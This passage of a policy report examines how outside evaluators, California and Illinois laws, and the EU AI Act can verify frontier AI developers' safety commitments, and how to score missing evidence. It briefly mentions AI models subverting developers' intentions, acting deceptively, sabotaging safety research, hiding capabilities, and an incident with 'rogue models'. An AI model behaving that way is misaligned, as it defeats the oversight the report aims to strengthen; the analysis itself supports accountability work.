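- Evaluators have full editorial control over what they publish, and they disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.
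- Frontier companies don't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment or reward depends on their findings.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, their findings, what access they had and the terms they worked under.

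The condition about disagreement would help most when evidence is ambiguous. If two evaluators saw the same access logs and only one was satisfied that the developer had met its commitment, readers would know to treat a score of "met" with caution.

Bak-Coleman (2026) questions whether evaluators can be trusted to police their own independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he criticises AEF-1, an earlier set of operating conditions from the same group. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it lets an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that AEF-1 can't stop the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation.

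Brundage and colleagues concede this last point. They want progress by the end of 2026 on research into ways to pay auditors without relying on the audited company. At level 3, they would require the money to come from another source, which would make auditors less dependent on the company for fees but not for access.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. According to Mowshowitz, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

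The companies' terms were less generous at first. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to observe the evaluators at work, which would likely discourage people from speaking frankly to the evaluators.

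Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

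Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes six METR employees with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Other evaluators get less under a system of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
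|---|---|---|
| First (includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may publicly challenge redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

News reports differ on what METR can't see. According to Reuters, METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead says Anthropic may redact customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture from what METR publishes. A reviewer scoring a promise about how Anthropic handles customer data could record "met, according to METR" if METR can see the data but not publish it, but may have to record "not assessed" if METR can't see it.

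OpenAI signed the agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's agreement is one of the more detailed. According to its announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months will test four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions and that no model has attempted this during internal use.

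Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This gives OpenAI a lot of power over what Apollo can publish from those conversations. But if OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

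At least some of these evaluators can tell the public about a refusal. Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess, and Transluce has committed to publishing which of its requests OpenAI declined. METR says its report on Anthropic will describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work, which should include any important refusal. First-tier evaluators at Anthropic are in a weaker position because Anthropic must approve their reports and could block one that includes complaints about access.

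Evaluators can report a refusal only if they know what to ask for, and they often learn that from employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, frightened employees would tell evaluators less in interviews, and an evaluator could easily mistake their silence for a lack of problems.

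None of these arrangements appears to go beyond level 2. METR's broad access at Anthropic resembles level 2 most closely, but level 3 would require several years and the authority to examine any system, process or decision. Apollo's four months would be long enough for level 2, but its four claims cover only part of what OpenAI does. If METR checked who can access Anthropic's model weights, the best verdict it could support would therefore be "met on the systems and dates examined".

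## Laws that compel evidence or require audits

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI see what those companies agreed to show them, but three laws leave developers less choice. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish information about their safety work since January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit from 2028. In the European Union, officials enforcing the AI Act have been able to demand documents and examine models since 2 August 2026.

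| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer publish? | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same, plus a redacted audit report | A summary of its training data, but no safety framework |
| What may it redact? | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security or that other laws protect | The same | Little need to redact, since most evidence goes to officials in confidence |
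| Who can demand the rest? | Nobody, under the act itself | The auditor | The European Commission |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

New York's RAISE Act follows the same template as the other two state laws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Like California's law, it requires no audit.

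### What California makes developers publish

SB 53 puts its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including securing unreleased model weights against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders.

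A company that published nothing about how it protects its weights would therefore break this law. A reviewer could mark the duty to describe security practices "unmet", but would still have to mark the practices themselves "not assessed". The law sets no minimum standard, so a company with weak security could comply by describing its practices and following them.

Deadlines are much clearer than in the Seoul commitments. A developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it releases the model, and the report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. If xAI released a model like Grok 4 today without any report, it would probably be in breach on launch day. When a developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

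*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a company that redacts a document to describe the "character and justification" of what it removes, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. These duties resemble two of METR's four tests, scope and justification. But the company applies them to itself, and it doesn't have to weigh the public's interest or explain whether the missing passage matters to its conclusions. The redaction rules also don't require it to justify leaving sensitive details out of the document from the start.

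SB 53 does not expressly give anyone the right to demand the unredacted text. California's Attorney General, the only official who can sue for penalties, could presumably get it in an investigation or a lawsuit, and the five-year retention rule means it should still exist by then.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company follows its framework. It excuses a false statement only if the company made it in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that publicly claimed to have no unauthorised users without ever checking its permissions list might therefore break the law even if it believed the claim. The ban gives reviewers a little more reason to trust what companies publish.

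Reviewers should be more careful about what they infer from the law's incident-reporting rules. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to a state agency, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, or in a larger catastrophe that the definition covers separately. If a thief copied the weights and did nothing harmful with them for a year, the company would not have to report the theft. Individual reports are also exempt from California's public records law, and the public gets only anonymised annual totals.

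### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of ignoring what this rating required. The watchdog said OpenAI should have had safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do.

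OpenAI replied that the promise didn't apply. The company admits in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and could suggest that every model rated High in cybersecurity needs these safeguards when employees use it. It says it meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

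The safeguards are less disputed. OpenAI monitored its employees' use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledges in the system card that this could not prevent harm in the way its formal report on safeguards for internal use would require. The verdict therefore depends mostly on what the framework meant and what the model could do.

| When the framework requires the safeguards | Long-range autonomy | Verdict |
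|---|---|---|
| For every model rated High in cybersecurity | Irrelevant | Unmet |
| Only for models that also have long-range autonomy | Present | Unmet |
| Only for models that also have long-range autonomy | Absent | Not applicable |
| Only for models that also have long-range autonomy | Unknown | Not assessed |

OpenAI argues for the third row, but the fourth row fits the evidence better even if OpenAI's reading of the framework is right. OpenAI writes that it has no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had to rely on its own experts' judgement and on proxies such as the TerminalBench benchmark. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

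The system card also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release and found that it kept making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This doesn't prove that the model could pursue a plan of its own for that long, but it makes a confident judgment of "absent" harder to defend.

OpenAI also treated two gaps in its evidence differently. It had no definitive proof that the model had reached the High level in cybersecurity, but assumed so as a precaution because it couldn't rule it out. It also had no robust test of autonomy, but there it assumed that the model fell short. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, its own reading would have required the safeguards. The company could answer that the model passed all three cybersecurity tests but did not show long-range autonomy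 on the proxies. That distinction is fair if the proxies are good, but OpenAI says its evaluations of this ability are not yet robust.

Others have also questioned OpenAI's reading of its framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed, though she was arguing the Midas Project's side. A reviewer should score the wording in force on the day of the release, because OpenAI could have amended it beforehand and outsiders had no other way to know what the company meant.

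Under SB 53, the ambiguity may help OpenAI less than it seems to. The good-faith exception covers statements, such as a claim to have followed the framework, but the separate penalty for failing to follow the framework has no such exception.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The lack of a public case is therefore very weak evidence that OpenAI complied. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were questioning whether OpenAI had complied with the same safeguard, this time after an incident with rogue models.

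Google's framework promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. On 12 February 2026, the company updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a difficult reasoning benchmark. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model applied, then added that further tests had shown the update was safe to release. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later with a separate model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

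The promise to evaluate is rated "not assessed" because Google said it had kept the promise but showed no results at the time. Whether Google also owed the public a report on 12 February depends on whether it had released a new or "substantially modified" model. SB 53 requires each developer to explain in its framework how it decides this, but an outsider would need Google's internal records to check the decision.

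### Illinois's annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it goes "a significant step further" than the other state laws by requiring audits. The rules on frameworks and redactions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are nearly identical to California's. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large frontier developer if that is later, a company must also hire an independent auditor every year.

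The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the whole section on frameworks, including its duty to follow its own. The written report must include:

- whether the company has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and how to improve
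- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls
- the method of the audit and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the names of the people involved and any conflicts of interest
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. For the promise about model weights, this should include the permissions list and the access logs. The company may require auditors to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Those rules could protect the weights, but an auditor without notes will have trouble explaining a finding a year later. The act also doesn't expressly entitle auditors to interview staff or test a model, and it has no procedure for settling disputes over what is reasonably necessary.

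The law also doesn't provide for an audit that can't reach a conclusion. Suppose an auditor confirms that a company published everything on time and limits access to its model weights, but the company has no records of the insider-threat programme described in its framework. The auditor might report substantial compliance with one exception, or might call the missing records a material deviation. If records were missing for most of the framework, the auditor couldn't tell whether the company had complied.

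An auditor could probably report that it could not determine whether the company complied. The act requires audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", and in finance those standards allow a disclaimer of opinion. The report must also describe *whether* the company substantially complied, which seems to leave room for that answer. The consequences for the company are much less certain. If it had refused to hand over its records, the Attorney General could argue that it never had the audit the act requires, since access is part of the requirement. If it had cooperated fully and the records didn't exist, it would have a better case that it had met its duty to be audited, though the auditor could still criticise its internal controls.

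The Illinois legislature could remove most of this doubt by adding "could not be determined" to the permitted conclusions and requiring the auditor to list every request the company refused. Under the existing rule, an auditor must describe the information they reviewed, but they could do so without mentioning the documents they didn't get.

Readers of the audit will also see less than the auditor wrote. Within 30 days, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, and the act entitles them only to a version "with redactions" even if they ask for more. The company makes the redactions, subject to the same duty to justify them, and may bind the auditor to confidentiality. If the summary changed "we could not determine this" to "the auditor found no violations",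 it might break the ban on misleading statements, but the auditor might not be free to say so.

Employees could fill some of the gaps. Illinois and California both protect staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Neither state includes outside evaluators or auditors among those recipients, so an engineer who told an auditor that the access logs were incomplete might have to rely on other laws for protection. In California, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway, so missing evidence at that stage counts against the company.

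Gallagher objects more broadly to audits of this kind because companies write the standards they are audited against. She reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, and left the more detailed commitments of its Responsible Scaling Policy outside the law's scope. She thinks an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant with the new framework because it was designed to be easy to comply with. She also presents Dean Ball's opposing view that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to set good ones.

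An audit report should name the document it covers. A finding that Anthropic complied with its Frontier Compliance Framework is much narrower than a finding that it kept its safety commitments. A scorecard that covers both the framework and Anthropic's voluntary document would still need evidence about the voluntary one.

California has also passed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state, and SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Enrolment could help the public identify auditors and complain about bad ones, but it wouldn't give auditors access to developers' records.

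The companies have also promised audits at the federal level, but only voluntarily. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the signatories agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If a signatory never hired an auditor, a reviewer could mark that promise "unmet", but the accord gives nobody the power to fine the company. The accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois lets developers comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document only if it requires independent audits on terms at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

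### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act relies more on officials requesting evidence than on companies publishing it. *Article 91* lets the European Commission require a company that provides a general-purpose AI model to hand over documents and information. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. The formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, and the deadline. According to Blue Note Logic's *Power to request documentation and information*, a panel of independent scientific experts can also prompt a request by making a substantiated case for one.

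These formalities are useful to a reviewer because, if a company misses the deadline on an Article 91 request, there is a record of exactly what it was asked and when the answer was due. A company that ignores a vague email may not have understood what the sender wanted.

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself, for instance when the documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies. It can appoint independent experts to do this and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Unlike the Illinois act, the law therefore provides for cases where a reviewer receives an answer but still cannot reach a verdict.

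Under Article 101, a company can be fined if it intentionally or negligently fails to answer a request, gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the Act's main rules on these models. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, gives it as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation in California.

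The AI Office began to use these powers in August 2026. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the office sent its first requests to more than 30 providers. In the Future of Life Institute's voluntary survey, four of nine companies didn't reply. The office can expect a better response because companies that ignore it risk a fine.

If the answers on security describe who can access the model weights, EU officials may be able to judge a promise that public scorecards can't. But the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the answers may never become public. Until the Commission publishes a finding, an outside reviewer should keep the promise at "not assessed", and could add that the Commission has asked about security. The Commission sent its request to more than 30 companies at once, so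 the request is not a sign that it suspects any one of them.

### When refusing is a breach of its own

Suppose a company has promised to let only staff whose jobs require it open its model weights, and the Commission asks for the list of people who can. A reviewer would then score both whether the company met its legal duty to answer and whether it kept its promise.

| What the company does | Duty to answer | Promise to limit access |
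|---|---|---|
| Supplies a complete list of staff who all need access | Met | Met on that date |
| Supplies a complete list that includes the sales department | Met | Unmet |
| Supplies a list that omits half the names, and the Commission finds out only that names are missing | Unmet | Not assessed |
| Refuses to supply the list | Unmet | Not assessed |

The Commission can fine the company in the last row for its refusal without establishing whether its list shows no problems or includes the sales department. A scorecard should likewise record the refusal as a proven breach, but should not on that basis also record a breach in the row about access.

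Counting the refusal in the overall score can also make the review look more complete when the reviewer has learned nothing new about the company's safety work. The invented company from the first section, with 4 commitments met, 2 unmet and 4 not assessed, had a score range of 40% to 80% and coverage of 60%. Suppose a regulator asks for the records on the last four and the company refuses. If the reviewer adds the duty to answer as an eleventh item and marks it "unmet", the range falls to 36% to 73% (4/11 to 8/11), but coverage rises to 64% (7/11). A reviewer can avoid this by scoring cooperation with regulators separately from the safety commitments.

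A fine for refusing also has to be large enough that a company doesn't gain by hiding evidence. A company whose records proved five separate violations of the Illinois act would face a maximum penalty of $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other four, or $13 million in total. If it instead blocked the audit and this counted as its first violation, it would risk a penalty of only $1 million that year, though it would also risk a lawsuit in which the records came out anyway. The EU's much higher maximum fine makes refusing less attractive, and a company that withholds documents may still have to let the Commission's experts examine the model.

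## Whether silence should count against a developer

When a regulator is entitled to a document, a company that refuses to supply it breaks its obligation, whatever the document shows. Public scorecards mostly deal with companies that were not obliged to respond. Even so, a well-known argument in economics implies that readers should assume the worst about a company that stays silent.

### Why all but the worst should publish

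Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller can leave the box unlabelled or label it vaguely, but can't lie. If the label reads "at least six", sensible buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best by stating the true number.

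Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything.

Suppose an auditor has privately scored how well four AI developers protect their model weights, and the scores are 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100. Each developer has a certificate of its own score that it can publish for free. Readers know the four scores but not which developer got which.

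1. If nobody publishes, readers assume that each company has the average score, 50. The companies with 60 and 80 can do better than that, so they publish.
2. Readers now know that the two silent companies have 20 and 40, an average of 30. The company with 40 publishes.
3. The company with 20 is the only one left, so readers know its score whether it publishes or not.

If AI developers were in this position, a reviewer who scored missing evidence as zero would be doing what a rational reader already does. Companies would also disclose without a law requiring it. Grossman asked what such a law would add to a ban on lying, and in this model it adds nothing.

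### Where the assumptions fail

The argument is much stronger for some safety commitments than for others. The White House commitments include one about insider threats and another to reward outsiders who report security flaws, for example through a bug bounty.

| What the argument assumes | Bug bounty | Insider-threat programme |
|---|---|---|
| The company has the evidence, and readers know it | Yes, a bounty needs published rules | Often unclear |
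| Publishing the evidence is free | Nearly, and the company wants outsiders to see it | No, details could help a thief |
| Readers can check what the company publishes | Yes, by reporting a flaw | Hardly |

Robert Verrecchia modelled the effect of disclosure costs in 1983. According to lecture slides by Zhu, a manager in Verrecchia's model discloses information only if it is better than a threshold.

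Suppose publishing a certificate harms each of the four developers as much as losing 15 points would, because rivals and thieves can learn from it. The company with 80 still publishes, since keeping 65 is better than being judged at the average of 50. The silent companies now average 40, so the company with 60 publishes too and keeps 45. That leaves the companies with 20 and 40, which average 30. The company with 40 would keep only 25 if it published, so it stays silent. A reader who assumes the worst will think its score is 20, half the true figure.

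The same steps with other costs give these results:

| Cost of publishing | Companies that publish | Average score of the silent companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 40, 60 and 80 | 20 |
| 15 points | 60 and 80 | 30 |
| 25 points | 80 | 40 |
| 35 points | None | 50 |

If disclosure costs a developer 35 points, readers learn nothing from its silence. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) describes Verrecchia's general finding that the threshold for disclosure rises with the cost of disclosing. The threshold falls when the information is more precise, because withholding precise information does the firm more harm. A reviewer could therefore learn more by asking how many people can open the weights than by asking whether access is "appropriately limited", since a company with a good answer to the precise question has more reason to give it.

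Zhu adds that disclosure could become less harmful over time, which might explain why some firms report late. A developer may have good reasons to hide the details of a defence it is using today, but those reasons are weaker for one it replaced two years ago. Reviewers could easily find out whether secrecy was the real obstacle by asking about the old defence.

A company may also have no evidence to publish. Milgrom acknowledges that his model assumes buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He mentions that a buyer might not know how many facts the salesman has, but doesn't explore this case. Ronald Dye took up this kind of uncertainty in 1985. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces high quality but keeps quiet about low quality. Buyers can't tell whether a silent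 seller has bad results or no findings, so they value the bad product slightly too highly.

Suppose there are 80 developers, 20 at each of the four scores (20, 40, 60 and 80). An auditor has certified half the companies at each score, and publishing a certificate is again free. The 20 companies with certificates for 60 or 80 publish them, and the other 60 companies stay silent. Two thirds of the silent companies, 40 in all, have no certificate to hide, and their true scores average 50. The other 20 are hiding a certificate for 20 or 40. The average true score of all 60 silent companies is about 43, so a company with a certificate for 40 is better off hiding it.

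Excusing every company that lacks evidence would be a mistake, because companies decide what evidence to collect. If reviewers always excused a missing audit, a company that expected to fail one would not commission it. A reviewer can reduce this problem by first asking whether the records exist. A yes or no answer gives a thief very little help, and a company that says yes can't later claim it had nothing to show.

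The argument's other weakness is that it relies on verification. Grossman assumes that buyers can verify a seller's statements after the sale, for example by counting the apples. He contrasts this with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because it isn't clear what "best" means. A company's claim to have a "robust" insider-threat programme can't be verified for the same reason.

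Grossman suggests that when quality is hard to verify, a seller can instead offer a warranty against a visible failure. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built but can tell when it breaks down. A developer could similarly promise to announce any confirmed theft of its weights within 30 days. This would be weaker than a car warranty, because the developer may not notice that somebody has copied its weights. Still, a developer that refused to promise even this would be harder to trust than one that only kept its defences secret.

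Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to hear only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the least favourable one he reported. If a survey has room for three test results, for example, a company might report that its safeguards blocked 95%, 90% and 85% of attacks. Readers should assume that its safeguards blocked 85% or less in similar tests it didn't mention, but they have no reason to assume 0%.

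### Are readers sceptical enough?

Even if companies have the evidence and can publish it for free, the argument fails if readers don't draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act on whatever was disclosed. The researchers also asked the players what they believed, to compare their beliefs with their behaviour.

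Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information when they didn't get repeated feedback.

In the example of the four developers, suppose the companies scoring 60 and 80 have published for free, and readers assume that a silent company scores 45, when the true average of the two silent companies is 30. The company scoring 40 now gains by staying silent, so the process stops. The company scoring 20 gets 25 points more than it deserves.

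Reviewers have good reason to explain a blank row rather than leave readers to interpret it. People who read AI scorecards rarely get the repeated feedback that might make them more sceptical of a company's silence, because the truth about its internal security may never come out. A reviewer who writes "not assessed" could add a sentence such as "Companies that run a bug bounty almost always advertise it."

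But the game doesn't show that people trust AI developers too much. Its senders had the information they withheld, whereas a silent developer may not have it. A reader who assumed the worst about every silent developer would be too suspicious.

### How much silence should change the estimate

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a company kept a promise, given that it has published nothing about it:

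$$P(\text{kept}\mid\text{silent})=\frac{P(\text{silent}\mid\text{kept})\,P(\text{kept})}{P(\text{silent}\mid\text{kept})\,P(\text{kept})+P(\text{silent}\mid\text{broken})\,P(\text{broken})}$$

$P(\text{kept})$ is the prior, meaning the reviewer's estimate before looking for evidence. $P(\text{silent}\mid\text{kept})$ is the share of companies keeping the promise that publish nothing about it.

Take 200 companies and a prior of one half, so that 100 kept the promise and 100 broke it. Assume that every company that broke it stays silent. For a bug bounty, suppose that 95% of the companies that kept the promise would publish evidence. For weight security, suppose that only 30% would. (All these figures are invented.)

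| | Bug bounty | Weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the promise and published | 95 | 30 |
| Kept the promise and stayed silent | 5 | 70 |
| Broke the promise and stayed silent | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that a silent company kept the promise | 5/105, or about 5% | 70/170, or about 41% |

Silence about a bug bounty is therefore strong evidence that there isn't one. But when a developer says nothing about weight security, the estimated probability that it has good security only falls from 50% to 41%, which is too small a drop to justify an accusation. A scorecard that gives zero in both cases treats strong and weak evidence alike. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% on weight security, but if few companies publish evidence about it, that figure mostly reflects how little they disclose.

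The results also depend on the reviewer's prior. If the reviewer starts 80% confident that a company keeps its promises, silence lowers that confidence to 17% for the bug bounty and 74% for weight security.

They also depend on how well the reviewer searches. If the reviewer misses one in ten of the 95 companies that published evidence of a bug bounty, then on average 9.5 of them will look silent, and the chance that a company with no visible evidence kept the promise rises from 5% to 13%. Wang and colleagues supplemented their manual search with an AI search tool and reviewed hundreds of documents, but they don't claim to have found everything.

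Published claims are also weaker evidence when few of the companies that kept a promise say so. If ten of the 100 companies that broke each promise falsely claimed to have kept it, 95 of 105 claims about a bug bounty would be true (90%), but only 30 of 40 claims about weight security would be (75%).

A reviewer should be careful about counting the same silence several times. The promise on weight security has three parts. Suppose a company keeps either all of them or none. If its silence on each part were separate evidence, the estimate would fall from 50% to about 26%. But the company may have a policy of publishing nothing about security. In that case, the reviewer learns no more from silence on three parts than from silence on one, and the estimate should stay at 41%.

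The publishing rates are the hardest numbers to get. An evaluator with confidential access to several companies could count how many of those that kept a promise had published evidence of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, also provides some indirect evidence. When companies were asked to submit reports for the index in 2024, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 indicators. Some of this information was harmless. For example, several companies clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data, so they had no such work to disclose.

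A reviewer should still enter "not assessed" even when the estimated chance that a silent company kept its promise is only 5%. Marking all 105 companies that were silent about a bug bounty as "unmet" would wrongly accuse five of them of breaking their promise. The reviewer could print the estimate next to the entry and explain the assumptions.

Reviewers can also use estimates like these to calculate an expected score within the range. The invented company with 4 commitments met, 2 unmet and 4 not assessed had a range of 40% to 80%. If two of the unassessed commitments were like the bug bounty and two were like weight security, the reviewer would expect the company to have kept about 0.9 of the four, which gives an expected score of 49%. The range should remain the main result, because the expected score depends on guesses about publishing rates.

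### What each scoring method rewards

Developers will respond to the way reviewers score them. If a developer has kept 12 of its 20 safety commitments and broken the other 8, and has records of all 20, its score depends on which records it publishes.

| What the company publishes | Missing evidence scored as zero | Missing evidence left out | Score range | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
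| Only its 12 successes | 60% | 100% | 60% to 100% | 60% |
| One success | 5% | 100% | 5% to 100% | 5% |
| Everything except four successes that it keeps secret for security reasons | 40% | 50% | 40% to 60% | 80% |

If the reviewer leaves missing evidence out of the score, the company gains 40 points by hiding its failures. It can then also hide 11 of its 12 successes and keep all 40 points.

The best argument for scoring missing evidence as zero is that it gives the company a strong reason to publish its successes, since publishing 12 instead of one raises its score from 5% to 60%. But the company gains nothing by admitting its eight failures, and may get bad press if it does.

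The method also deducts 20 points from the company in the last row for four secrets that it may be right to keep. The company could regain those points by publishing details that help thieves, or by publishing something vague and hoping that the reviewer accepts it. A reviewer who gives full marks for "We maintain a robust insider-threat programme" rewards companies for publishing a sentence that takes a minute to write.

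Rewards for disclosure can also change what companies do. In *The Real Costs of Disclosure*, Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2013) distinguish "hard" information, which a firm can disclose, from "soft" information, which it can't. They argue that a policy of high disclosure leads managers to improve the hard information at the expense of the soft, even when disclosure itself is free. For instance, an AI developer might spend its security budget on training courses, because it can publish how many employees completed them, and neglect the harder job of making engineers comfortable reporting a colleague's suspicious behavior.

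Low scores may put only limited pressure on developers. Wan and colleagues found that the five Frontier Model Forum members in their index all scored in the middle. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

A reviewer can reduce some of these problems by requiring specific evidence. For the insider-threat programme, this might be who runs it, which systems it monitors and when somebody last tested it. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state what evidence would be enough, and suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies could publish a report on what they have done. As with the Seoul deadline, a reviewer could then mark a missing report "unmet". However, detailed requirements favour companies with large compliance departments and might worsen the distortion that Edmans and colleagues describe.

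When evidence is too sensitive to publish, a company's refusal to let an evaluator inspect it confidentially should count against the company much more than not publishing it does. Suppose that 90% of the companies that protect their weights properly would allow a private inspection, and that every company that doesn't protect them properly would refuse. If the prior probability that a company kept its promise is one half, a refusal lowers it to 10/110, or about 9%, whereas not publishing lowers it only to 41%. But a refusal means much less if a good company might also reject the terms, for example because the evaluator does business with a competitor.

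Wang and colleagues also point out that companies can probably disclose some additional information without harming their finances, reputation or security. For example, a developer could say who last tested the security of its model weights and when, without describing the test. Reviewers should be less willing to accept security as an excuse for withholding facts like these.

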